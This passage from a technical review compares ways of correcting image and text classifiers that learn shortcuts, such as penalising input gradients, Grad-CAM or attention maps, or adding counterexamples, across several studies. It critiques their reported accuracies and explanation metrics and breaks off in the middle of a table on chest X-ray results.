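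HINT didn't help on the clothes dataset. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding the right region isn't enough to overcome the shortcut, but that alone doesn't explain why accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when they gave HINT masks that covered only half of that region. Unstable training may be part of the cause, since HINT needed very different weights on the explanation loss for the two datasets (1,000 for digits and 0.1 for clothes).

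Counterexamples were the most sensitive to incomplete masks. When the mask covered only half of each square, they improved accuracy on digits by 6.7 points, compared with 20.0 for full masks. The altered copies still contained half the square, and the original images remained in the data. RRR with input gradients improved accuracy by almost the same amount with half masks (19.6 points) as with full masks (19.9). RRR also needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the shortcut, while counterexamples needed many more.

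In practice, a user corrects a model that has already learned the shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues imitated this by training normally for 50 passes before switching on the correction. All the methods in the table recovered, but with RRR the accuracy first dropped sharply. This may be because the first steps do almost nothing but reduce the penalty, which in the small model was over 400 times as large as the cross-entropy after ordinary training.

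None of the methods improved accuracy on real photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches next to the lesion were the known shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues found that the network might also be using other features, such as dark corners in the images, which the masks didn't cover.

### Changing the attention

If a model has a built-in attention map, a user can edit the map and see the prediction change at once. Mitsuhara and colleagues corrected about one in six misclassified ImageNet photographs this way, without retraining their attention branch network (ABN). For 81% of these photographs, the right label was already among the network's five most probable classes, so many needed only a small change in the ranking.

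To make corrections last, they retrained the network to produce the edited maps itself. They added an explanation loss to the two cross-entropies that ABN already uses:

*L* = *L*ₐₜₜ + *L*ₚₑᵣ + γ‖*M*′ − *M*‖

*M* is the network's map, *M*′ is the edited map, and γ is the weight of the new term. Training updated both branches but not the earlier layers that compute the features.

For this experiment, 43 people edited 30,917 attention maps of misclassified training images, about 720 each. The images came from the 100 ImageNet categories on which the network did worst. Editors dragged a mouse over each image to add or remove attention while the tool showed the three most probable classes. Because they could keep adjusting a map until the network's answer was right, the edited maps may reflect what worked for the network as well as what people thought relevant.

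| Test categories | Network | Error without ABN | Error with ABN | Error after training on edited maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ResNet18 | 9.00% | 8.40% | 6.20% |
| 10 | ResNet34 | 9.60% | 7.60% | 7.40% |
| 10 | ResNet50 | 12.00% | 11.20% | 10.80% |
| 100 | ResNet152 | 31.90% | 31.16% | 30.88% |

(The 100-category ABN also included an additional attention module.)

These gains are small for the work involved. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 images per category. If the researchers used it, the best result on ten categories is a difference of 11 images out of 500, and the ResNet34 result is a difference of one. On 100 categories, the edited maps corrected a net 14 images out of 5,000. The paper also doesn't compare these networks with an ABN that received the same additional training without edited maps.

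The results on photographs of 200 bird species look better. The figures must be accuracies, as the paper's text treats them, although the table labels them as errors: the top-5 figures are higher than the top-1 figures, and top-5 error can't exceed top-1 error. For ResNet34 with ABN, training on human maps raised accuracy from 31.0% to 38.2% when the network started from random weights, but only from 68.3% to 69.3% when it had been pretrained on ImageNet. Human maps may help most when the network has little other information about which parts of an image matter.

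The researchers simulated the feedback on these birds. Nobody edited the network's maps, and the target maps were built from circles that people in an earlier study had drawn around the parts that distinguish two species. The researchers simulated feedback in a similar way for 201 retinal photographs, using doctors' outlines of diseased areas, and accuracy with ResNet50 rose from 97.2% to 99.2%.

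### When the rest of the model ignores the attention

Suppose the small model first weights its features by attention of 0.5 each, then multiplies them by weights 2 and 6. The contributions are still 1 and 3. A user asks for no attention on feature two, and training reduces that attention to 0.1, which lowers the feature's contribution to 0.6. But the loss on the attention map doesn't constrain the later weight of 6. If training on the labels raises that weight to 30, the contribution returns to 3, even though the attention map nearly matches the user's request. The RRR penalty would still be large, because it depends on the attention and the later weight together.

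Selvaraju and colleagues make this argument and tested it. They trained the same question-answering model with the same human maps and the same ranking loss, but applied the loss to its attention instead of its gradients. These are the accuracies on VQA-CP:

| Training | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human maps | 39.49% | 45.21% | 11.96% | 42.98% |
| Loss on attention | 39.37% | 43.02% | 11.89% | 45.00% |
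| Loss on gradients (HINT) | 46.73% | 67.27% | 10.61% | 45.88% |

They also hid regions of the image one at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. In this model, attention was a poor guide to which regions mattered. Its rank correlation with the score changes was only 0.10, compared with 0.48 for the gradients.

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that supervising attention is ineffective, but on questions in the "other" category, supervising attention achieved most of HINT's improvement. HINT's advantage comes almost entirely from yes/no questions, where a model can also gain by changing how often it answers "yes". The paper has no comparison with random maps, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on people having marked the right regions.

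### Supervised attention for text

Models that read text can learn from marked words in the same way. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) applies this to transformers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. The explanations come from *e-SNLI* (2018), a dataset in which people explained the right answer in their own words and highlighted the words that led to it.

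The method turns highlighted words and free-text explanations into separate target distributions of attention over the words, then trains the model to match the average of the two. If people highlighted words only in the second sentence, the method uses the free-text explanation alone, so that the model still attends to both sentences.

A transformer has many attention maps, called heads, that work in parallel. Supervising all of them improved accuracy, but supervising only three worked best. According to the paper, this is because different heads learn different functions, and forcing them all towards the same words can interfere with this. Unsupervised heads also let the model keep using words that the user considers irrelevant, so the most accurate setting may not be the one that constrains the model most.

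### Masks without a person

Drawing thousands of masks takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for ways to get them automatically. Ross and colleagues used the model itself. They trained a network, marked the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trained a new network with the RRR loss so that it had to find another rule. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored the accuracy the network had without the squares, but by the last repetition, the network had begun to use the squares again in some cases. The procedure doesn't identify which rules are good, so an expert still has to choose among the networks.

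*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to identify what is relevant when training driving and robot-control networks to imitate recorded expert demonstrations. The vision-language model uses sampled frames from a demonstration to describe the task and list the objects that might appear. An object detector then finds those objects in every frame. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the vision-language model selects the ones that matter for the expert's action, such as a pedestrian on the road but not one on the pavement.

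The system turns the chosen objects into a map *g* with soft bright spots, including fainter ones for where the objects were in the previous four frames. The training loss is

*L* = *L*(imitation) + λ‖(1 − *g*) · ψ²‖

where ψ is the output of the network's last convolutional layer, enlarged to the size of the image. The penalty discourages any activity outside the bright spots. It needs no second derivatives, because ψ is available in the forward pass. But activity isn't the same as influence. The penalty also applies to features that later layers ignore, and features inside a bright spot can still contain information from elsewhere in the image.

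In a driving simulator, the masks raised the average driving score from 47.8% to 62.4% on routes from the training data and from 12.2% to 30.2% on new routes. The method also scored about two points higher than the best of six methods that used recordings of where people looked. This lead is smaller than the standard errors (3.9 and 2.8 points), so the machine's masks seem to have done about as well as human gaze.

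The gain depended heavily on the spots from earlier frames. With masks based only on the current frame, the scores were 49.8% and 16.0%, not far above ordinary training. The earlier frames may help by filling in objects that the detector missed.

Gong and colleagues also tested a robot arm with unrelated objects in the background. After ordinary training, the robot lifted a carrot in one of ten attempts and pulled a pot in none of ten. With the masks, it lifted the carrot in seven attempts and pulled the pot in six.

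The system reassesses relevance only when the set of visible objects changes, so it can miss other changes that matter. If a pedestrian steps off the pavement while the same objects stay in view, the mask may continue to leave the pedestrian out. The system also doesn't use the trained network's explanations. It applies masks to every frame, whether or not the network has made a mistake there, while a user in explanatory interactive learning responds to an error they have seen.

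## Experiments that compare the two kinds of explanation

To test whether the kind of explanation matters, researchers have to give similar models the same feedback through both a post-hoc and a built-in explanation, and few have done so. Satriani and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between Grad-CAM and bounded logit attention (BLA), the module that selects cells of the last convolutional layer.

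### Grad-CAM and BLA on the same photographs

Satriani and colleagues presented their study at a conference in 2025 and posted it online in February 2026. They wanted to correct classifiers that infer a person's gender from irrelevant cues, such as objects in the background. They selected 1,830 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday images. Each shows a single person, and half are labelled female and half male. They trained six networks and continued with EfficientNet-B0, one of the two most accurate. It classified 74.58% of the test photographs correctly before any correction.

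In each round, the system picked five photographs, and COCO's ready-made outlines of people served as simulated feedback. The researchers used this feedback in three ways. The "right for the right reasons" (RRR) loss penalised explanations that highlighted the background. CAIPI added one, three or five copies of each photograph with an altered background. A hybrid method combined the two. The researchers ran RRR and the hybrid once with Grad-CAM and once with BLA, which gives eight matched pairs. The table shows the accuracies.

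| Method | Photographs picked | Copies | Grad-CAM | BLA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | Uncertain | none | 68.42% | 69.85% | 1.43 |
| RRR | Confident and correct | none | 71.12% | 72.35% | 1.23 |
| Hybrid | Uncertain | 1 | 70.02% | 71.58% | 1.56 |
| Hybrid | Uncertain | 3 | 62.88% | 64.15% | 1.27 |
| Hybrid | Uncertain | 5 | 64.89% | 66.42% | 1.53 |
| Hybrid | Confident and correct | 1 | 73.32% | 74.85% | 1.53 |
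| Hybrid | Confident and correct | 3 | 71.95% | 73.22% | 1.27 |
| Hybrid | Confident and correct | 5 | 70.85% | 72.18% | 1.33 |

BLA had the higher accuracy in every pair, by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. However, only one of the sixteen corrected networks was more accurate than the uncorrected network, by 0.27 points.

The choice of photographs affected accuracy more than the choice of explanation. In these runs, picking photographs that the network classified correctly and confidently raised accuracy by 2.5 to 9.1 points compared with picking ones it was uncertain about. With CAIPI alone, the same choice lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 7.6 points.

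### How many photographs the differences amount to

According to the paper, the training, validation and test sets contain 1,198, 257 and 257 photographs. That totals 1,712, leaving 118 of the 1,830 unaccounted for. The test set was probably those 118 photographs, or another set of the same size, because the accuracies of the uncorrected network and all six CAIPI networks are possible with 118 photographs but not with 257. For example, the uncorrected network's 74.58% is 88 out of 118. With 257 photographs, 191 correct answers would give 74.32% and 192 would give 74.71%.

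Satriani and colleagues point to CAIPI's best accuracy, 75.42%, as evidence that a better-grounded model need not be less accurate. That figure represents 89 correct answers on 118 photographs, up from 88.

The accuracies for RRR and the hybrid don't correspond to a whole number of correctly classified photographs out of either 118 or 257. They could be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't mention multiple runs. BLA's advantage over Grad-CAM would be between one and two photographs out of 118, or three to four out of 257.

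The eight pairs aren't independent, because they share the same data and the same starting network. Eight wins out of eight is therefore weaker evidence than eight fair coin tosses all landing heads, which has a 1 in 256 chance. The gap is also nearly constant, so it may have existed before any correction. If adding the BLA module made this network 1.4 points more accurate, every pair would show the gap even if both explanations were equally useful for feedback. The paper reports no uncorrected network with BLA that could rule this out, although it isn't the obvious explanation, since Baumhauer and colleagues mostly found slightly lower accuracy with BLA.

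The results on fairness involve similarly small numbers. Women accounted for 53.8% of the uncorrected network's errors and 52.0% after CAIPI with confident photographs and five copies. On 118 photographs, that is a change from about 14 men and 16 women to about 19 men and 21 women. The errors are slightly more balanced, but the network makes more of them for both groups. (The reported shares don't exactly match whole numbers of errors, so these counts are approximate.)

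### What moved the maps towards the person

The paper also measures how well the explanations match the outlines of the people. The uncorrected network's map marked only slightly more of the person's pixels (35%) than of the background's (31%). After CAIPI with confident photographs and five copies, the figures were 49% and 18%. For the hybrid with BLA, confident photographs and three copies, they were 48% and 17%.

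BLA also overlaps better with the outlines in seven of the eight pairs, but the two methods' scores aren't directly comparable. The researchers scored the Grad-CAM runs on thresholded Grad-CAM maps and the BLA runs on BLA's own masks. The two methods could produce different maps for the same network, so a higher score doesn't show that the BLA network relied more on the person. Computing Grad-CAM maps for both networks would have made the comparison fairer.

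CAIPI achieved the best overlap, and it used neither explanation to make the correction because its copies require only the outlines. Grad-CAM served only to measure the result.

It's also unclear how BLA contributed to the RRR runs. According to the text, the loss compares the outlines with the Grad-CAM or BLA maps, but the printed formula penalises input gradients and contains neither map. A reader would have to check the code to see which quantity the loss penalises. The choice matters because later layers can compensate for a penalty on BLA's weights alone.

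The feedback had two weaknesses. First, CAIPI's copies changed the background by operations such as inverting its colours or reducing the number of shades. A kitchen with inverted colours keeps the shapes of a kitchen, so the network could still use it as a cue. Second, the outlines include clothing, which Satriani and colleagues list among the stereotyped cues they want to address, so highlighting a skirt improves a map's overlap score.

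### Contribution maps in B-cos networks

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, made a larger comparison with a different built-in explanation. They used *B-cos networks*, whose output for an image *x* equals the pixel values multiplied by a matrix *W*(*x*) that the network computes from the same image. The score for class *k* is

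*s*ₖ = Σᵢ *W*ₖᵢ(*x*) *x*ᵢ

and the explanation shows the separate terms of this sum. A pixel with a value of 0.5 and a weight of 4 contributes 2 points to the score. Training encourages the weights to align with the input, so they come to resemble the patterns they respond to.

A contribution map is a built-in explanation because its entries add up to the score. It isn't an attention map, since the network doesn't use it to decide which parts of the image to process. It also doesn't show exactly how the score would change if someone changed the image. Setting the pixel in the example to zero removes its 2 points, but also changes *W*(*x*) and therefore the contributions of other pixels.

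For comparison, Rao and colleagues explained a standard ResNet-50 by multiplying each pixel by its gradient. They note that in this type of network the product faithfully gives the pixel's linear contribution, so the standard network's score can be broken down in a similar way. But its maps are much noisier, which they suspect makes them harder to train.

They measured maps with the *energy score*, the share of all positive contributions that falls inside a box around the object:

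energy score = (positive contributions inside the box) / (all positive contributions)

The *energy loss* is the negative of this score, so training raises the share inside the box. Suppose the pixels inside the box contribute +6 in total, while some background pixels contribute +2 and others −5. The energy score is 6/8 = 0.75. Training can raise it to 1 by removing the +2, even if the background still lowers the class score by 5. The loss therefore discourages a network from using the background as evidence *for* a class, but not as evidence against it.

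The energy loss doesn't require the map to fill the box, unlike a loss that compares the map with the box pixel by pixel. This is useful because boxes, though quicker to draw than outlines, include some background. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, the energy loss worked almost as well, while the pixel-by-pixel loss did clearly worse.

The table shows the best reported energy scores for pixel-level corrections on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs that often contain several kinds of object. F1 measures classification by combining the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the network finds. The 𝒳-DNN is a ResNet-50 variant for which integrated gradients needs only one backward pass.

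| Network | Explanation | Energy score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Contribution map (built in) | 71.7 | 79.4% |
| 𝒳-DNN ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 62.3 | 68.9% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Gradient × input | 55.8 | 69.0% |

B-cos is clearly better on both measures. It had the highest energy scores before the correction and improved the most. However, the networks differ in more than their explanations, and the researchers again scored each one on its own kind of map.

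Applying the loss at the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM also works, corrected the maps of all three networks. The built-in explanation therefore has an advantage mainly for detailed, pixel-level maps. Training is slower when these maps are corrected directly, but for B-cos networks, a correction at an intermediate layer improved them about as much and made training 1.7 times as fast.

The corrections needed few annotations. With boxes for 1% of the training photographs (25 in total), the energy score of a B-cos network rose by up to 23 points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. Boxes for 10% of the photographs worked about as well as boxes for all of them.

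### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

Rao and colleagues also tested whether the corrections changed the networks' predictions. They used Waterbirds-100, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training images, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, so a network can classify all of them by the background. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

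The researchers drew on boxes for a random 1% of the training images, about 48 of 4,795. These are the accuracies with the energy loss:

| Network | Layer of the correction | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | No correction | 43.4% | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| B-cos | Input | 56.1% | 40.4% | 71.2% |
| B-cos | Last convolutional | 53.1% | 41.0% | 71.1% |
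| Standard | No correction | 53.7% | 39.6% | 70.8% |
| Standard | Input | 47.9% | 42.4% | 71.2% |
| Standard | Last convolutional | 60.7% | 56.1% | 78.1% |

In every row of the table, accuracy is lower for landbirds on water than for waterbirds on land, which the paper calls the worst group. Correcting the B-cos network raised its accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, an improvement highlighted in the main text. The same correction raised accuracy on landbirds on water by only 3.2 points, and the network still misclassified about 60% of them.

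The standard network did best when its explanation was corrected at the last convolutional layer. That explanation is nearly the same as Grad-CAM, so correcting a post-hoc map produced the most accurate bird classifier. Correcting the same network's pixel-level maps instead lowered its accuracy on waterbirds on land by 5.8 points.

The ranking changed when the researchers reversed the task, training the networks to recognise the background and treating the bird as irrelevant. A pixel-level correction then raised the B-cos network's overall accuracy from 80.1% to 83.6%, while a last-layer correction raised the standard network's from 78.1% to only 78.9%. The corrected results are averages of four runs that often differed by several points. They show that the network with the best pixel-level maps on PASCAL VOC isn't always the one that a correction helps most, but they don't support a general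 preference for either kind of explanation.

### Gradients, Grad-CAM and an attention branch

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, compared penalties on three explanations: input gradients, Grad-CAM and the built-in map of an attention branch network (ABN). They used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions, to mark the images instead of a person. They gave CLIP a phrase such as "a photo of a bird" and used Grad-CAM to find the parts of each image that matched it. They then penalised each classifier when its explanation highlighted areas outside those parts.

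The experiments used Waterbirds-95%, in which about 5% of the training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, and a set of COCO photographs labelled by apparent gender. They also used masks from two versions of CLIP, one based on a vision transformer (ViT) and one on a ResNet-50. The table gives accuracies on validation images.

| Penalised explanation | Source of the masks | Birds, average of both classes | Women classified as women |
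|---|---|---|---|
| ABN attention | CLIP ViT | 86.93% | 68.4% |
| Grad-CAM | CLIP ViT | 87.20% | 70.2% |
| Input gradients | CLIP ViT | 88.25% | 68.6% |
| ABN attention | CLIP ResNet-50 | 86.10% | 60.4% |
| Grad-CAM | CLIP ResNet-50 | 84.44% | 66.2% |
| Input gradients | CLIP ResNet-50 | 87.26% | 72.2% |

Input gradients did best on the birds with both sets of masks, but the margins were small. With the ViT masks, penalizing gradients got only three more of the 266 waterbirds right than penalizing attention did. ABN beat Grad-CAM with one set of masks and lost to it with the other. On women in the COCO photographs, switching masks changed ABN's accuracy by eight points, more than the gap between any two explanations with the ViT masks. If this pattern holds more widely, the quality of the feedback matters at least as much as the kind of explanation when choosing a system.

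For their main tests, Petryk and colleagues used the same explanation method on every network, which avoids the yardstick problem in the gender study. The method, RISE, hides random parts of an image and observes how the output changes. They then checked whether the highest point of the RISE map fell on the bird, a test known as the *pointing game*. These are the results on Waterbirds-100, where the accuracies are averages over ten runs:

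| Network | Accuracy on the worst group | Highest point on the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.3% | 46.5% |
| ABN without masks | 41.6% | 26.0% |
| Standard with a penalty on input gradients | 56.7% | 59.3% |

The gradient penalty improved both measures. But ABN, which received no feedback here, classified the hardest birds better than the standard network, even though its maps pointed at the bird much less often. Ranking these two networks by their maps would have put the less accurate one first. RISE maps can be wrong, so they don't prove that ABN ignored the birds.

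Petryk and colleagues chose their training settings using validation images with balanced backgrounds, an advantage that a user who doesn't suspect the shortcut wouldn't have. Rao and colleagues kept the shortcut in their validation images, so the accuracies in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) criticise the pointing game for checking a single pixel and ignoring the map's other highlights. They also consider CLIP's maps too coarse to serve as masks, so they used detailed outlines to train the Grad-CAM maps of six types of network, including transformers. On photographs of pets, the maps overlapped the animals by 67% to 80%, compared with at most about 5% for networks trained on masks from CLIP. Much of this gap may come from the choice of loss. Their loss rewards a map for filling the outline, which is also what the overlap score measures,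 while the comparison method mainly suppresses highlights outside the mask.

### Feedback on a gate that the prediction can bypass

None of these experiments isolates the effect of building in the explanation, because the networks or the penalties also differ in other ways. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* by training the same attention map with the same boxes and changing only whether the network used the map to make its prediction.

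They added a *gate* to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. For each cell *u* with feature vector *H*ᵤ, the gate computes a value between 0 and 1,

*M*ᵤ = σ(*v*·*H*ᵤ + *b*)

where *v* and *b* are learned and σ is the sigmoid function. A loss trains *M* to be high inside the box and low outside it. In the built-in version, the classifier receives the average of *M*ᵤ*H*ᵤ. In the bypass version, it receives the plain average of *H*ᵤ, so the prediction doesn't depend on the gate.

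The researchers then computed a Grad-CAM map for every version from the features before the gate. They drew a box around the brightest part of each map and counted a hit if this box overlapped the true box sufficiently. The localisation score is the share of hits, averaged over three definitions of sufficient overlap. The table shows results on photographs of 200 bird species, averaged over three runs.

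| Training | Localisation score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 0.584 | 74.9% |
| Boxes train the gate, prediction bypasses it | 0.683 | 75.1% |
| Boxes train the gate, prediction uses it | 0.715 | 74.8% |
| Boxes train the class activation map directly | 0.769 | 73.7% |
| Boxes from other photographs train the gate | 0.619 | 73.4% |

The bypass version kept 76% of the improvement. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the loss on the gate, which also adjusts the layers beneath it that the classifier shares. Making the gate part of the prediction added only 0.032. Another version multiplied the features by 1 + *M*/2, so that the gate could strengthen a cell but never weaken it. It scored 0.714, so the benefit doesn't depend on the gate blocking the background.

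Training the class activation map directly, which is close to training Grad-CAM itself, gave the best localisation but lowered accuracy by about one point. The higher-scoring method also differed between two sets of chest X-rays. Direct training scored 0.361 on the first set, compared with 0.209 for the built-in gate, but the gate scored slightly higher on the second, at 0.427 compared with 0.420.

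These results depend on the type of network. With a transformer called Swin-T, the built-in gate raised the localisation score from 0.280 to 0.896, but this apparent improvement came from the way the gate affected the Grad-CAM map. Grad-CAM's gradients pass back through the gate, which can add the gate's own shape to the map. When Liang and colleagues treated the gate's values as constants in the gradient calculation, the predictions stayed the same but the score fell to 0.256, below that of the uncorrected network. On ResNet-50, the same check changed the score by only 0.003.

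A smaller study of manufacturing defects, *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026), also found that training one map may do little to improve another. The study trained the average activation of a network's channels to match masks of the defects. It reports that the Grad-CAM maps improved significantly for only one of four networks, ResNet50. With generated images added to the training data, the score of ResNet50's maps rose from 0.485 to 0.537, on a scale where random maps would score 0.5.

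Liang and colleagues also tested their bird classifiers without maps, by adding noise and blur to part of each photograph. When they damaged only the background, the corrected network, which has the built-in gate, was 72.0% accurate and the uncorrected network 71.1%. When they damaged only the bird, the corrected network was 2.1% accurate and the uncorrected network 4.8%. Both differences suggest that the corrected network relies more on the bird, but they are small compared with the change in its maps.

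## Whether a corrected explanation means a corrected model

Users who check a corrected model's new explanations to see whether the correction worked may be looking at the same explanations that the training was meant to improve. To find out how much the model itself changed, researchers explain it with methods that weren't used in the training, or alter only the shortcut and see whether the predictions change.

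### Traces of the square in other explanations

Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, corrected networks on Decoy MNIST and then explained each network in four ways. They used a *wrong-reason score*, which is the share of the masked area that a map highlights:

WR = (highlighted pixels inside the mask) / (all pixels inside the mask)

To decide which pixels count as highlighted, they set the map's negative values to zero, rescale the rest to between 0 and 1, and apply a threshold. Here the mask covers the 16 pixels of the grey square, so a map that highlights four of them scores 25%.

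| Explanation | No correction | Penalty on input gradients (RRR) | Penalty on Grad-CAM | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 7.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 19.0% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% | 36.9% |
| *Test accuracy* | 78.9% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 98.9% |

The RRR loss removed the square from the input gradients and from the closely related integrated gradients. Grad-CAM still marked 13.3% of the square, and LIME marked 32.1%.

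One reading is that the network still uses the square and the penalty only stopped the gradients from showing it. A gradient measures the effect of small changes, so a network could have a zero gradient at the square and still change its output when LIME hides the square completely.

The other reading, that Grad-CAM and LIME are wrong, looks more likely. The squares in the test images have random shades, so a network that relied on them would make mistakes, yet the corrected network's 98.8% accuracy matches that of the same network trained without squares. Counterexamples also left similar traces in Grad-CAM and LIME, although they change only the data and not the explanations. Grad-CAM's traces may come from its coarse grid. In this network, the corner cell of the last convolutional layer draws on a 14×14-pixel area that includes part of the digit, so Grad-CAM can display evidence from the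 digit's strokes over the square.

Accuracy can't rule out a weak influence that rarely changes the predicted digit. A network trained without squares would be a useful comparison, but the paper gives no wrong-reason scores for one. If that network also scored about 13% with Grad-CAM and 32% with LIME, the traces would be errors in the explanations. Friedrich and colleagues write that the corrected networks still rely on wrong reasons, but they also question whether the explainers are reliable.

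The maps can also make a successful correction look like a failure. HINT, which rewards the model when its Grad-CAM map highlights the digit, raised accuracy to 96.6%, but the Grad-CAM score for the square also rose, from 38.7% to 46.8%.

The paper's remedy is to penalise several explanations at once by adding their losses. Penalising both input gradients and Grad-CAM reduced the Grad-CAM score to 3.1%, but LIME still marked 29.6% of the square. Adding a third penalty, based on estimates of how individual training examples affect a prediction, lowered the LIME score to 27.9%. Accuracy was 98.1% with two penalties and 98.3% with three, slightly below the 98.8% for RRR alone. The combinations produce cleaner maps, but there is no sign that the networks depend less on the square.

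The skin-lesion photographs are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how much the coloured patches mattered to the network. Friedrich and colleagues reported in their 2022 comparison that penalising Grad-CAM reduced its wrong-reason score from 35.2% to 0.9%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. LIME, applied to the same network, still marked 34.7% of the patches.

*Stable but Wrong* (2026) measures reliance on a shortcut without using an explanation. The researchers added a small marker to 9,000 test photographs and counted how often this changed the prediction:

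*S* = Pr[*f*(*x* with marker) ≠ *f*(*x* without marker)]

The rate was 0.335 for a network that had learned to use the marker and 0.012 for a matching network trained on clean data. Correcting the first network with counterexamples reduced its rate to about 0.101, which removed roughly 72% of the difference between the two. The corrected network was still about eight times as sensitive to the marker as the clean one.

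### Whether the content of the feedback matters

A correction can also improve a model for reasons unrelated to what the user marked. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) reran the question-answering experiments with HINT and added the missing comparison with random rankings. Human rankings raised accuracy on questions with unfamiliar answer patterns from 40.1% to 48.2%, but random rankings also raised it, even when they changed with every pass through the data. HINT also lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%, which suggests that its additional loss mainly stopped the model from memorising typical answers.

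*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that the usual tests hide the benefits of visual grounding training because they include questions where the model never receives the relevant visual information. The feedback can also be poor. In one dataset, choosing relevant objects by their position gave an average of 5.4 per question, but only 2.6 remained after their content was checked.

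*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) did find a benefit that depended on the human feedback. It combined four training objectives. In the table, *x*ₑ is the input with only its relevant parts, *x*ᵤ is the input with only its irrelevant parts, *e* is the person's map and *ẽ* is the model's saliency map.

| Objective | What training asks for | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The right answer from the relevant parts alone | cross-entropy of *f*(*x*ₑ) |
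| Uncertainty | Equal probabilities for all answers from the irrelevant parts alone | distance of *f*(*x*ᵤ) from equal probabilities |
| Invariance | No saliency on irrelevant parts | sum of \|*ẽ*\| over irrelevant parts |
| Alignment | A saliency map like the person's | 1 − cosine similarity of *e* and *ẽ* |

Sufficiency and uncertainty use the feedback to change what the model sees. Invariance and alignment use it to change the explanation.

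On questions about artificial scenes of simple shapes, again with unfamiliar answer patterns, the four objectives together raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random feedback, accuracy fell to 33.3%. Alignment alone gave 41.6% and sufficiency alone gave 40.9%. Showing the model random subsets of the objects gave 39.1%, so more than half of the improvement from sufficiency needed no human feedback.

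Ying and colleagues also examined four million predictions to see when plausible maps accompany correct predictions. Among the most faithful explanations, about 12.5% of predictions with the least plausible maps were correct, compared with about 90% of those with the most plausible maps. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy. So a map that matches the user's expectations is encouraging only if separate evidence shows that the map is faithful.

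### Penalising the map or changing the image

Dembinsky and colleagues tested the four VisFIS objectives on shortcuts they built. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the type of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, using the outline of the clothes as the feedback mask.

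They measured accuracy on images with a randomly assigned shortcut, and on images that contained only the clothes or only the shortcut. The *foreground preference* is the clothes-only accuracy minus the shortcut-only accuracy, so a network that is right on 60% of the clothes-only images and 90% of the shortcut-only images has a foreground preference of −30 points. Their main measure of plausibility was the share of the saliency map that falls on the clothes. They measured faithfulness by deleting pixels.

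Invariance and alignment raised the share of the map on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency, which trains the network on images of the clothes alone, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and also improved foreground preference, but improved the maps only modestly. A user who compared the maps would therefore probably choose the less effective correction. The transformer showed the same pattern, though it had less room for improvement.

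Even these accuracy gains may be overstated. According to the main text, the researchers chose each loss's weight by its accuracy on the random-shortcut test images, then reported the gain on those same images. Picking the best of five weights this way can produce a small gain by chance, so the 1.6-point gain is more doubtful than the 4.8-point gain.

The improvements in the maps also depended on the explanation method. The training penalised input gradients, and the benefit carried over to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients, but less consistently to LIME and other methods that hide parts of the image. Friedrich and colleagues found much the same on the digits with squares.

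Alignment did much better in the original VisFIS experiments, where it was the best single objective. This is possibly because those models received a list of detected objects, each with its own features, so training could reduce an object's importance fairly cleanly, whereas the networks in the newer study worked from pixels. The benefits of the four objectives also didn't add up when combined in the newer study, although the researchers didn't tune the combination as a whole.

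### Shortcuts inside the marked area

None of the objectives worked reliably against the colour cast. Cutting out a shirt removes the background but leaves the tint on the shirt, so a network trained on the cut-out image can still predict the label from the tint. A penalty on saliency outside the shirt has the same weakness, because the network can detect the tint from a few pixels of the shirt. Training on copies of the image with different tints would break the link between tint and label, but the user would first have to know that the tint was the problem.

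Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found a similar problem in medical images. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays taken from the front or from the back. In the training images, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were X-rayed from the same direction, and in the test images this was reversed. The masks were boxes that doctors had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

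The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that a network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower one means the reversed shortcut is misleading the network. The overlap measures how well the input-gradient map matches the boxes, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Training | AUC | Overlap with the boxes |
|---|---|---|
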